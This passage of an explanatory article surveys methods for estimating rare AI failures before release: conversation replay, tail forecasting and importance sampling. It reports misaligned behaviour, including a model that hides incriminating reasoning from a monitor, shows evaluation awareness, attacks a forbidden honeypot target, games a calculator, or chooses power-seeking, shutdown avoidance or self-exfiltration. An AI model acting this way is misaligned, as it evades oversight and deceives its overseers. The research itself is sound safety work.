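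They traced such errors to two sources, using a further replay. Let r(5.4 → 5.2) be the rate when GPT-5.4 continues conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment, r(5.4 → 5.4) the rate when it continues conversations from its own, and r(5.4) its rate in real use. Then

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)].

The first ratio on the right measures the effect of using old prefixes, since the model and the replay system stay the same. The second measures how far the replay system departs from the real product. If one is too high and the other too low, they partly cancel.

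With a perfect replay system, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. The error for calculator hacking was 21-fold, so the replay system must account for at least a factor of eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the real product's, which they have since fixed.

Developers cannot calculate this split before release, because the new model has no conversations of its own yet. But they can replay the current model's past conversations using that same model and check whether its known failure rates reappear. If the rates don't reappear, the predictions for the next model are suspect too.

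This check would not reveal a change in what users ask. Observed rates also drifted while a single model was in use, typically by more than they changed between successive models, although OpenAI was changing the models' standing instructions during that time. The researchers suggest using the most recent conversations.

Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files, websites and other software that keep changing. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict. The researchers instead had another language model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, asking a judge model to tell the real ending from a simulated one. At first the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected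 from guessing, when the imitating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only versions of online services.

OpenAI later used this approach to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 internal coding tasks. The monitor flagged GPT-6 Astra for serious misconduct 34 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. If the two models were equally likely to be flagged, a gap this large would occur less than once in a thousand comparisons.

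The gap may still overstate the improvement. The monitor used the models' written reasoning to detect misconduct, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information there, so the monitor may catch a smaller share of its misconduct. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of a possible evaluation in 9.6% of the replayed sessions, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. The gap in detected misconduct remained when OpenAI excluded tasks on which either model's reasoning showed such awareness, but the models may have been aware without writing it down.

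### How rare a failure the method can find

Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4's real traffic would contain no new kind of misalignment at a rate of about 0.003% or more. They assumed that their audit would notice any new kind that occurred at least ten times in the sample of about 700,000, and that there were at most ten new kinds. To keep the total chance of missing one below 5%, they allowed each a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. The threshold is the rate θ at which

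P(Binomial(700,000, θ) < 10) = 0.005.

This requires an expected count of 20, so θ is 20/700,000, or one reply in 35,000 (0.00286%). At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume, a behaviour at this rate would occur about 70,000 times a day.

The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on the audit having perfect recall. There is little evidence for that, since the audit's one known success was with calculator hacking, which was relatively common. If the audit needed 50 occurrences to notice a new behaviour, the threshold would rise to 0.01%. The 0.003% figure also applies to the check after release, whereas the simulation had only about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations available, for which the same rules give a threshold of 0.01%.

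At this scale, the method cannot reliably detect much rarer failures. The researchers give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including one such failure. By the rule of three, raising that chance to 95% would require about 30 million conversations.

One proposed way to detect rarer failures is stratified sampling, in which the developer replays more of the conversations where misalignment is likely, then corrects for the oversampling. Suppose all the one-in-10-million failures occur in an identifiable 1% of traffic. The failure rate within that 1% is one in 100,000, so a million conversations from it would contain about ten failures instead of 0.1. Multiplying the measured rate by 0.01 gives the overall rate. But the developer has to know which conversations to oversample,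 and still needs to sample the rest of the traffic in case the guess is wrong. The method also doesn't help if the failure depends on a new ability or tool that the model has no occasion to use in old conversations.

Even if each unknown kind of failure is below the threshold, together they may be common. A thousand kinds that each occur once in a million replies add up to one failure per thousand replies. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds this combined probability, known as the missing mass. The Good–Turing estimate of it is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of replies sampled. If five kinds of failure each appeared once in 100,000 replies, the estimated chance that the next reply would contain a new kind would be 0.005%.

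A developer who keeps checking such an estimate and stops when it looks good will stop too early more often than the stated error rate implies. Li and colleagues correct for this with an imaginary gambler, who bets that new kinds of failure appear less often than some rate u. Each run multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λ(u − z), where λ is the size of the bet and z is 1 if the run reveals a new kind of failure and 0 otherwise. If the missing mass were u or more, the gambler would not expect to profit, so a large enough fortune rules u out. The resulting bound stays valid however often the developer checks it. It was tighter than a Good–Turing bound adjusted for repeated checks on a collection of real coding sessions. It covers only the probability of an unseen failure, which could be trivial or catastrophic.

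### Choosing between representative and targeted tests

Targeted tests can cover situations that rarely occur in ordinary traffic. In OpenAI's honeypot test, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked a forbidden target in more than half of runs, but a million ordinary conversations might include no opportunity for such an attack.

Williams and colleagues also tried to estimate failure rates in real use from scores on the Challenging Prompts. For each category, they fitted the relationship between three earlier models' scores and their observed rates. GPT-5.4 had no failures in the test for help with non-violent wrongdoing, and the fit implied a rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The observed rate was 11.4, and the simulation had predicted 12.0. Choosing prompts on which an earlier model failed can also make its successor look better than it is, because some of those failures were chance outputs that even the earlier model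 would probably not repeat.

Models also recognise many targeted tests. The researchers gave complete sessions to a separate copy of GPT-5.2, which classified 98.9% to 100% of sessions from each group of conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The clues included exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py". In alignment tests, grading or oversight came up in the tested model's reasoning in 62% to 76% of sessions, compared with about 0.1% of real and replayed conversations.

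In this experiment, however, GPT-5.2 continued conversations from its own deployment. A new model would see its predecessor's replies and might notice that it had not written them. The conventional tests also did not include the Challenging Prompts, which are targeted but come from real conversations, so they may be much harder to recognise as tests.

Replaying conversations gives a better estimate than deliberate searching of how often users will encounter a behaviour, if that behaviour occurs dozens of times in the replay. Developers have to search deliberately for rarer and more serious failures.

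### Public conversations as a substitute for private logs

Outside researchers usually cannot see a company's conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors received free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their chats. The predicted rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat simulation correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

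Sheahan and Carroll (2026) studied two more models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* and found a correlation of 0.65 between the rates predicted from WildChat and those observed. About 95% of predictions were within a factor of 11 of the observed rate. Replaying WildChat conversations reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a similar rate to real use, even though the conversations predate the behaviour. But errors were much larger for the six categories most relevant to agents, which is unsurprising given that about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages.

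Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank models from four companies. Eleven of these models had published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that creates artificial conversations to provoke serious misconduct, and the two rankings of those models were almost identical (rank correlation 0.97). The WildChat ranking may reflect a general tendency to behave safely that extends to serious situations. But both rankings may instead mostly reflect common faults, such as inventing facts or complying too readily, in which case neither would show which model is most likely to do something rare and dangerous.

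## Forecasting the worst case from a small test

Replaying conversations can only measure failures that occur in the replay. In February 2025, Jones and colleagues proposed a way to forecast failures that a test has not produced. They measure how close each test query comes to causing a failure, then extrapolate from the queries that come closest to the much larger number of queries in deployment.

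### From near misses to a forecast

A single answer is either a failure or not, but a query's elicitation probability, p, can be anywhere between 0 and 1. Two queries that both get a refusal might have elicitation probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a trillion, so a developer who knows these probabilities learns something even from a test without failures.

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest p is a rough estimate of Q(1,000), and the tenth highest is a rough estimate of Q(100). The test gives no direct estimate of Q(100,000), because it probably contains no query that risky. To forecast it, the researchers convert each p to an elicitation score,

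ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p and has no upper or lower limit. They then assume that, among the riskiest queries, the share S(ψ) with a score above ψ follows

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. They choose a and b by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n and solving for the score gives the forecast for the one-in-n query:

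ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

Each tenfold increase in n therefore adds the same amount to the score, which is equivalent to dividing −ln p by the same constant each time. Suppose p is one in a million for the one-in-100 query and one in 10,000 for the one-in-1,000 query. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, and it is forecast to fall by a third of its current value with each further tenfold increase in n.

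| Number of queries, n | −ln p for the one-in-n query | p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.7 | 6.5% |

The forecast depends heavily on the choice of scale. A straight line fitted to ln p instead of ψ would match the same two measurements equally well, but it would predict a p of 1% at 10,000 queries, 100% at 100,000, and an impossible 10,000% at a million.

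### Why the tail might be a straight line

The case for this scale comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random values. Under its central theorem, if the suitably rescaled maximum of independent draws from one distribution settles into a stable distribution as the number of draws grows, that stable distribution belongs to one of three families: Gumbel, Fréchet or Weibull. The Fréchet family applies when the draws come from a distribution with a very heavy tail, the Weibull family applies to many distributions with an upper limit, and the Gumbel family applies to many others, including the normal and exponential.

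For a Gumbel distribution with location μ and spread β, the probability of exceeding x is

S(x) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β)).

When x is large, e^(−(x − μ)/β) is tiny. Since 1 − exp(−ε) is close to ε when ε is tiny, ln S(x) is close to −(x − μ)/β, a straight line in x. Jones and colleagues argue that if the highest score follows a Gumbel distribution, the upper tail of the individual scores has the same shape.

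The theorem doesn't determine which family a model's elicitation scores belong to, or how many queries are needed for a good approximation. The researchers expect a Gumbel distribution by analogy with training. As developers use more computing power to train a language model, the logarithm of its prediction error falls roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the computing power. Drawing more queries and keeping the riskiest one is also a kind of optimisation, so −ln p might fall in the same way. The analogy is a reason to try a straight-line fit, but researchers have to test whether it works.

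### Three forecasts from one line

The fitted line can be used to forecast all three of the researchers' risk measures. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries, and its forecast is Q(n). In the example, the riskiest of 100,000 queries would produce the behaviour about once in 60 attempts.

Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. To forecast it, the researchers find the n at which Q(n) equals the threshold and take 1/n. In the example, about one query in 2.6 million would have an elicitation probability above 10%.

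Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once. Because it depends on all the queries together, the researchers simulate it by drawing elicitation probabilities at random. They use the test results for common queries and the fitted line for queries too rare to appear in the test. In the example, aggregate risk is about 12% for 100,000 queries and 73% for a million, although the worst-query risks are only 1.7% and 6.5%. A developer who looked only for prompts that reliably break the model would miss most of this risk.

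### How accurate the forecasts were

For their misuse experiments, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries on each, all meant to extract harmful information. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast results for larger sets, then compared the forecasts with the actual results. They also made forecasts with a log-normal baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores in the test, so typical queries influence the forecast as much as extreme ones.

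A second set of experiments covered three kinds of misaligned action: seeking power, avoiding shutdown, and the model copying its own weights elsewhere. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 107 two-option questions under up to 100,000 different system prompts (standing instructions from a developer), and p was the probability that it picked the misaligned option.

The table gives the average size of the errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was too high or too low by a factor of ten.

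| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse, behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse, aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions, worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions, behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The line did better than the baseline throughout, but its average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. For misuse, its forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. If the 72% and the average error of 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The method is usually fairly close, but it sometimes fails badly, and it gives no error bar to show when. It underestimated worst-query risk, which is the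 more worrying kind of error for safety, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

All three misuse results in the table rely on proxies for harmful answers. For worst-query and aggregate risk, the researchers wrote one short harmful answer per topic and calculated the probability that the model would produce exactly those words. This takes little compute because it requires no sampling, but it leaves out every other way of giving the same information. For behaviour frequency, they used the probability of one important word, given the query and the words before it in the researchers' answer. This measure is relevant to an attacker who can write the start of the model's reply, but it overstates the danger from anyone else.

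They also ran a smaller test closer to real use, sampling 100 to 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries per topic and counting those that contained the important word. The average error for worst-query risk was 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that the highest p in the test would also be the highest in deployment gave an error of 0.47. When the highest p was below 50% in the test but above 50% in the larger set, the method predicted the rise above 50% three-quarters of the time. These results are encouraging, but they concern fairly large probabilities, because 500 answers are too few to measure a p much below 0.2%. The count also includes harmless answers that mention the word.

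The small errors for misaligned actions also need careful interpretation, because many of the elicitation probabilities were already large, which leaves less room for error on a logarithmic scale. On questions where no system prompt in the test had raised the probability of the misaligned option above 50%, the error rose to 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the baseline. A model's choice in an invented scenario may also be weak evidence of what it would do as an agent.

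The forecasts can help developers with a fixed red-teaming budget choose between generating many attacks with a cheap model and fewer attacks with a better one. They picked the more effective option in 63% of 223 comparisons, compared with 54% for always choosing the more commonly successful option. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

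No experiment extrapolated by more than a factor of about a thousand or tested more than 100,000 distinct queries per topic. Jones and colleagues suggest that reaching billions of queries would take only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale. But going from a thousand queries to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million, and an unusual kind of query is far more likely to appear among a billion queries than among 100,000.

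### Why the forecast is usually too high but sometimes far too low

Schwarzer and Niekum worked out where the errors come from. Let M be the number of test queries, N the number of deployment queries, and q(y) the score that one query in e^y exceeds. The forecast score minus the highest score in deployment is then

T + C − G + remainder,

where T is the rank term, C is the curvature term and G is the occupancy term.

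The rank term arises because the method has to estimate how rare each of the top test scores is. It treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,001 event. That score's actual rarity varies from test to test, averaging about one in 1,780 on a logarithmic scale. The method treats the tenth-highest score as a one-in-100 event, which is close to its average of about one in 105. Underestimating the top score's rarity makes scores appear to rise too quickly with rarity, so the forecast is usually too high.

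Forecasts have this error even when the tail is perfectly straight. In simulations with ten fitted scores, the average forecast exceeded the true one-in-N score by 1.4 times the slope of q when deployment was ten times larger than the test, 2.1 times when it was 100 times larger, and 2.8 times when it was 1,000 times larger. In the worked example, the average forecast from 1,000 queries to 100,000 would correspond to a p of 5.9% instead of 1.7%. Jones and colleagues noticed the same pattern in their red-teaming experiment, where forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and more so the further they extrapolated. A different rule for assigning rarities can remove the average error, but the random variation remains.

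The curvature term depends on the model. A straight-line forecast is too high if scores rise more and more slowly with rarity, and too low if they rise faster and faster. The remainder is small for some distributions, including the exponential and the log-normal. For very heavy tails, or scores with an upper limit, it can be as large as the rank term no matter how many queries the test includes.

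The occupancy term is the most dangerous because it always lowers the forecast. It appears when deployment contains a rare, high-risk kind of query that the test lacks. Suppose that 3 queries in 100,000 use an unusual trick that nearly always works. A test of 1,000 queries has a 97% chance of containing none of them, since (1 − 0.00003)^1,000 is about 0.97. A deployment of 100,000 queries has a 95% chance of containing at least one. In about 92% of cases, the developer would fit the line to ordinary queries and encounter the trick only after release. The forecast could then be wrong by many orders of magnitude, even if the line fit the test results very well.

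A somewhat larger test may not solve this. If it contains one or two examples of the trick, they may tilt the line sharply, and the forecast will vary a lot from one test to the next. The line describes the trick only when most of the ten highest scores come from it. At this rate, a test would need about 330,000 queries to contain ten examples on average.

Real prompts can cause underestimates too. Schwarzer and Niekum used prompts marked as toxic in the WildChat collection and defined p as the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, whereas forecasts in the misuse experiments were mostly too high. One likely reason for the difference is that Jones and colleagues generated all the queries on a topic from the same instructions, so a small sample was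 more likely to include every important kind of query.

So far, the test and deployment queries have come from the same distribution. If their distributions differ, the forecast has a further error equal to the gap between the two tails. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that this gap can become arbitrarily large as deployment grows, even if the two distributions are almost identical by standard measures of similarity. Such measures mostly reflect common queries, while the forecast depends on the rarest ones.

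### Training a model to fail predictably

If a model's behaviour on common queries carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones, no method that sees only common queries can make a good forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small test set and a large simulated deployment set, forecast the highest deployment scores from the small set, and train the model to reduce

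Σ wⱼ (forecastⱼ − actualⱼ)²,

where j runs over the deployment scores that are rarer than anything in the small set. The weights wⱼ make each further factor of ten in deployment size count equally.

A model could reduce this forecastability loss by becoming uniformly dangerous. In one trial without safeguards, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore uses only the parts of each training update that would lower an input's risk. It also penalises changes to the model's ordinary behaviour.

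In the first main experiment, a password game, the researchers told Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, never to reveal a password, then tested it with prompts meant to extract it. Only 0.32% of the prompts were highly effective attacks found by automated search, so a test set of 44 prompts usually had none, while a deployment set of 891 usually had at least one. On passwords the model had not seen in training, the new training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Correcting the forecasts afterwards, training the model simply to leak less, and combining the two each cut it by a factor of less than 6. The new training and the training to leak less each lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude.

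In the second experiment, a simulated agent crossed a grid while avoiding traps, and about 0.15% of the layouts had many traps. The risk score was the reward the agent lost compared with the best possible route. Forecastability training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14, no better than ordinary training for higher reward, which reduced it by a factor of 15. Forecastability training did better only when the researchers also corrected the forecasts afterwards, which raised its factor to 52 and that of ordinary training to 26.

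Some of the improvement arises because training can lower and compress the highest scores, which shrinks the forecast errors even if the tail is no straighter. In a harder version of the password game, the main method reduced the squared error by a factor of 185. After the researchers rescaled the scores to undo the compression, the squared error was about five times larger than before training. They regard the rescaled figure as a diagnostic, since lower and more compressed risks are a real benefit, but it suggests that the method mostly made the model safer rather than straightening its tail.

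They also developed a gentler version that limits how far the scores can move. It cut the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the harder password game and 3.2 on the toxic WildChat prompts, and most of this gain remained after the rescaling. The forecasts improved for 33 of 40 sets of WildChat prompts kept out of training. Earlier attempts to use the main method on these prompts had wrecked the models' ability to reply normally, because they applied the penalty for changing ordinary behaviour at the wrong point in the output.

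Training against a risk score can also make it a worse measure of risk. The score in the password game covered only the first token of the reply, so a model trained against it might have learned to leak the password later. To check, the researchers sampled 8,064 longer replies from each of several larger, 4-billion-parameter models. The original model leaked the password in 388 replies, 170 of them after the first token, and the trained model leaked it in none.

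This method is hard to use on an advanced model mainly because it needs the rare cases in advance. Both experiments included the rare attacks or layouts in the training data, and the held-out tests used new examples of the same kinds. After running one large test, a developer could use the training to get better forecasts from many later small ones. The training offers much less protection against a kind of failure that nobody has seen yet.

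### Using estimated risks without a fitted line

Angell and colleagues address the reliance on proxies. They estimate each query's probability of producing any answer that a grader would call harmful, by sampling from an altered model and correcting for the alteration. They then use these estimates directly to predict the risk from new queries. If F(τ) is the share of test queries with an elicitation probability of τ or less, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

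1 − F(τ)^n.

For example, if 1% of test queries have an elicitation probability above 10%, there is an 87% chance that at least one of 200 new queries will too.

To test this, the researchers used 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful questions, or 7,725 in total. They estimated F from a random 30% and found that it predicted the risk in the other 70% well. However, the random split put versions of almost every question in both groups, so the experiment shows that the method can predict risk for new wordings of the same questions, but doesn't show whether it can do so for new questions.

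The formula avoids assumptions about the shape of the tail, but it cannot predict a risk higher than any in the test. If no test query exceeds τ, then F(τ) is 1 and the predicted chance is zero for any number of new queries. But by the rule of three, if none of about 2,300 independent test queries exceeds τ, the share above τ could still be as high as 0.13%, which would give 1,000 new queries a 73% chance of including at least one such query. Angell and colleagues suggest combining their estimates with the line-fitting method, which would remove the need for handwritten target answers. The combined forecast would still be too low if the test lacked the most dangerous kind of query.

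## Sampling from an altered model and correcting for it

Angell and colleagues estimated risk by importance sampling, drawing samples from an altered model that fails more often than the original. The method is reliable only if the altered model produces every important kind of failure. Otherwise, the estimate can be far too low even when it looks precise.

### How the correction works

Let p(y) be the probability that the original model gives the answer y to a fixed prompt, and let f(y) be 1 if that answer is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The failure rate, μ, is a sum over all possible answers:

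μ = Σ p(y) f(y).

Let q(y) be the probability of the same answer under the altered model, which statisticians call the proposal. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(y) leaves the sum unchanged:

μ = Σ q(y) × [p(y)/q(y)] × f(y).

The right-hand side is an average over answers from the proposal, so a tester can draw N answers from the proposal, count each failure as p(y)/q(y) and each harmless answer as zero, and divide the total by N. For example, if the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in a million attempts and the proposal gives it once in a hundred, the proposal produces it 10,000 times as often. Each appearance therefore counts as 1/10,000 of a failure.

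If the proposal can produce every failure the original model can, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would equal μ on average over many repetitions of the procedure. The estimate leaves out any failure that has zero probability under the proposal, no matter how many samples the tester draws.

Evaluators can calculate the weights exactly, because a language model assigns a probability to every token it might write next. An answer's weight is the product of p/q over all its tokens, so small differences between p and q build up quickly. If the ratio is 1.1 at each of 100 tokens, the weight is about 13,800.

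The ideal proposal is the original model restricted to its failures:

q*(y) = p(y) f(y)/μ.

Every answer from this proposal is a failure with a weight of exactly μ, so one sample would give the right rate. Nobody can build it without already knowing μ, but it shows what to aim for. A good proposal fails often, and its failures occur in the same proportions as the original model's. Yang and colleagues divide the variance of the estimate into two parts that match these aims:

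variance/μ² = [(1 − r)/r + D/r] / N.

Here r is the proposal's failure rate, and D measures how much the relative frequencies of its failures differ from those of the original model's failures. If all failures of the same kind have the same weight, then D = Σ aₖ²/bₖ − 1, where aₖ is the share of the original model's failures that are of kind k, and bₖ is the corresponding share for the proposal.

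In ordinary sampling the proposal is the original model, so r is μ, D is zero, and the formula reduces to about 1/(Nμ), as in the earlier calculation of sample sizes. If the proposal instead fails 20% of the time, with different failures in the same relative proportions as in the original model, the formula gives 4/N. About 44 samples would then give a relative error of 30%, whether the true rate was one in a thousand or one in a billion.

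### When the proposal misses a kind of failure

Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions once in 10,000 answers. Half of these failures are plain lists of steps, and the other half are steps hidden in a story. A tester builds a proposal that makes the lists very common but barely changes how often the stories appear.

| Kind of failure | Original model | Proposal | Weight of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
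| List | 0.005% | 10% | 0.0005 |
| Story | 0.005% | 0.01% | 0.5 |

The tester draws 500 answers. The chance that none of them is a harmful story is (1 − 0.0001)^500, or about 95%. Such a run will contain about 50 harmful lists, so the estimate will be about 50 × 0.0005/500 = 0.005%, half the true rate. In the other 5% of runs, at least one harmful story appears. Each one adds 0.5/500, or 0.1%, to the estimate, making it more than ten times too high. Hardly any single run gives an estimate close to the true rate, even though the average over all runs is exactly right.

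In this example D is about 250, and nearly all the variance comes from the missing stories. Reaching a relative error of 30% would take about 28,000 samples, fewer than the 111,000 needed for ordinary sampling. But if the proposal had made the stories rarer, at one in a million, it would take 2.8 million samples, far more than ordinary sampling.

Yang and colleagues call this problem under-coverage. It is dangerous because a typical run shows no sign of it. A tester who sees 50 failures with identical weights would calculate a relative standard error of about 13%, and the 95% interval would exclude the true rate. The estimate is also likely to be too low, making the model look safer than it is.

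### Rare outputs from random inputs

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) was an early test of importance sampling on language models. The inputs are random, and the model always gives its most likely output. Part of the motivation was distribution shift, a change in the inputs between training and deployment. If no input becomes more than a thousand times as common, the failure rate can rise at most a thousandfold. A developer who expects a shift of that size and can tolerate one failure in a million therefore needs to show a rate of one in a billion before deployment, which is hard to do by ordinary sampling.

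One proposal for testing a model that behaves well only when it appears to be in training is to use an input distribution wide enough to give every possible deployment input at least a tiny probability. Testers would then check whether the probability of a catastrophic output is above zero. They would need a definition of catastrophe that the model could not meet by accident, and the resulting probability would not measure how often the model fails in real use.

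The experiments were much simpler. The researchers took transformers (the standard design for language models) with one, two and four layers, and fed them random sequences from eight distributions, such as hexadecimal characters, Spanish words and fragments of Python code. The "failure" was the model producing a particular next token that the researchers had chosen, with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion random inputs, then allowed each estimation method about 65,500 runs of the model.

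They tried two versions of importance sampling. One draws each input token independently, favouring tokens that tend to raise the target token's score. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs with a high target score. The walk can find inputs where a combination of tokens matters, such as when the target becomes likely only if the last two input tokens match.

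They also tried two versions of activation extrapolation, which doesn't have to find an input that produces the target. The simpler version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score of any token. The other records the model's final activations on ordinary inputs, splits each set of activations into two parts, and assumes the parts vary independently. Pairing every first part with every second part turns 65,500 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target.

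The table gives the typical size of the errors as a factor, calculated from the mean squared error of the logarithms.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every target | 12.7 | 13.7 | 14.0 |
| Extrapolation, bell curve | 11.1 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| Extrapolation, recombined activations | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
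| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Importance sampling was the most accurate approach at every model size, and the random-walk version did best on the larger models, where combinations of tokens probably matter more. Even so, its estimates were typically wrong by a factor of five or six. The figures also overstate the accuracy of all the methods, because Wu and Hilton first rescaled each method's estimates using targets whose true probabilities they knew, which a developer facing an unknown failure rate would not have.

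ARC, where the researchers worked, remains more interested in activation extrapolation, because importance sampling doesn't work if nobody can find an input that causes a failure. It gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, which is a scrambled code. Finding an input that gives a chosen hash is practically impossible, but the probability of getting that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. A deceptive model waiting for a signal that testers cannot produce might pose a similar problem.

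ARC also hopes to use the estimates in training. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate means finding inputs that cause failures and training on them, which developers already do and call adversarial training. Training a model to lower an extrapolated estimate would be a new technique. So far the argument is mostly theoretical. When Wu and Hilton gave the recombination method many more samples, its accuracy improved but levelled off below that of importance sampling. They attribute this to the method's false assumption that the two parts are independent.

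### Asking the same question 10,000 times

A filter can easily block a one-token output, so full answers that vary between attempts matter more. Angell and colleagues first measured how much a single attempt can miss. They asked five small open models 313 harmful questions without any jailbreak. They took one answer made up of the most likely tokens, then 10,000 randomly sampled answers, and used a fine-tuned language model to judge harm.

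| Model | Queries with a harmful single answer | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 look almost equally safe on one answer per query, but not on 10,000. Some of the increase in flagged queries could come from the judge's mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of queries even if the model always refused. But such mistakes probably don't explain most of the increase, because only 17.9% of queries were flagged for Olmo-3-7B. If false flags were equally likely on every query, a rate above about one in 50,000 answers would have produced more than that. To account for the 74% of queries flagged for Llama-3.1-8B, the judge would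 have to wrongly flag that model's answers about seven times as often.

To estimate each query's risk with fewer samples, the researchers used proposals that shift the model's activations as it writes. To keep the importance weights from becoming extreme, they could switch back to the original model after a certain number of tokens, making p/q exactly 1 for each later token. They could also blend the two models' probabilities at each token, so that the proposal can produce any answer the original model can.

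Blending the two models at each token can still produce enormous weights. In an equal blend, p/q can be as high as 2 at every token, so over 100 tokens the weight can reach 2^100, or about 10^30. A tester can limit the weights much more tightly by choosing at random, before each answer, whether to use the original or the altered model for the entire answer. With equal chances, no weight can exceed 2, even for harmful stories like those in the example, which would still be rare. The tester therefore never needs more than about twice as many samples as with ordinary sampling.

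On the harmful questions, estimates from 1,000 proposal samples mostly agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones. Angell and colleagues report that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and that 500 are enough for probabilities of around one in 10,000. They also estimated how often two models flattered the user or invented facts in reply to harmless but leading questions. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was bigger for flattery, which was rarer.

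The evidence is weaker for the smallest probabilities. At a true rate of one in 10,000, the 10,000 ordinary samples will often contain no failures. The researchers left queries without any failures out of the comparison, so it provides little evidence on whether the method underestimates such small probabilities. They also chose the proposal's settings using a tenth of the queries and applied the same settings to the rest. If a query tends to fail in an unusual way, the proposal could therefore sample too few of its failures.

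This matters for their most striking result, that rewording a question can greatly increase the estimated chance of a harmful answer. They estimated that Llama-3.1-8B had about a one in eight million chance of answering harmfully when asked about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. The estimate was 28% for the most dangerous of 25 ordinary rewordings, which asked for the "leading method" of encouraging such views. For Phi-4, rewording a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender raised the estimate from five in a trillion to 0.15%.

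The high estimates are easy to check by sampling directly from the original model, which did produce harmful answers to the riskiest rewordings after fewer attempts. A probability of five in a trillion is too small to check this way, and under-coverage could make that estimate far too low. The true ratios may therefore be smaller than estimated. But a model is not safe on a subject if it answers one version of a question more than a quarter of the time, even if it almost never answers another.

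### Training a proposal when no failures are available

Angell and colleagues needed some failures to choose their proposal, which is impractical if a failure occurs once in a billion answers. In September 2026, Yang and colleagues developed a method that can start without any. It repeatedly samples from the current proposal and adjusts it to raise a surrogate score. The method also penalises the proposal for departing too far from the original model. After training, the researchers freeze the proposal and draw new samples for the estimate.

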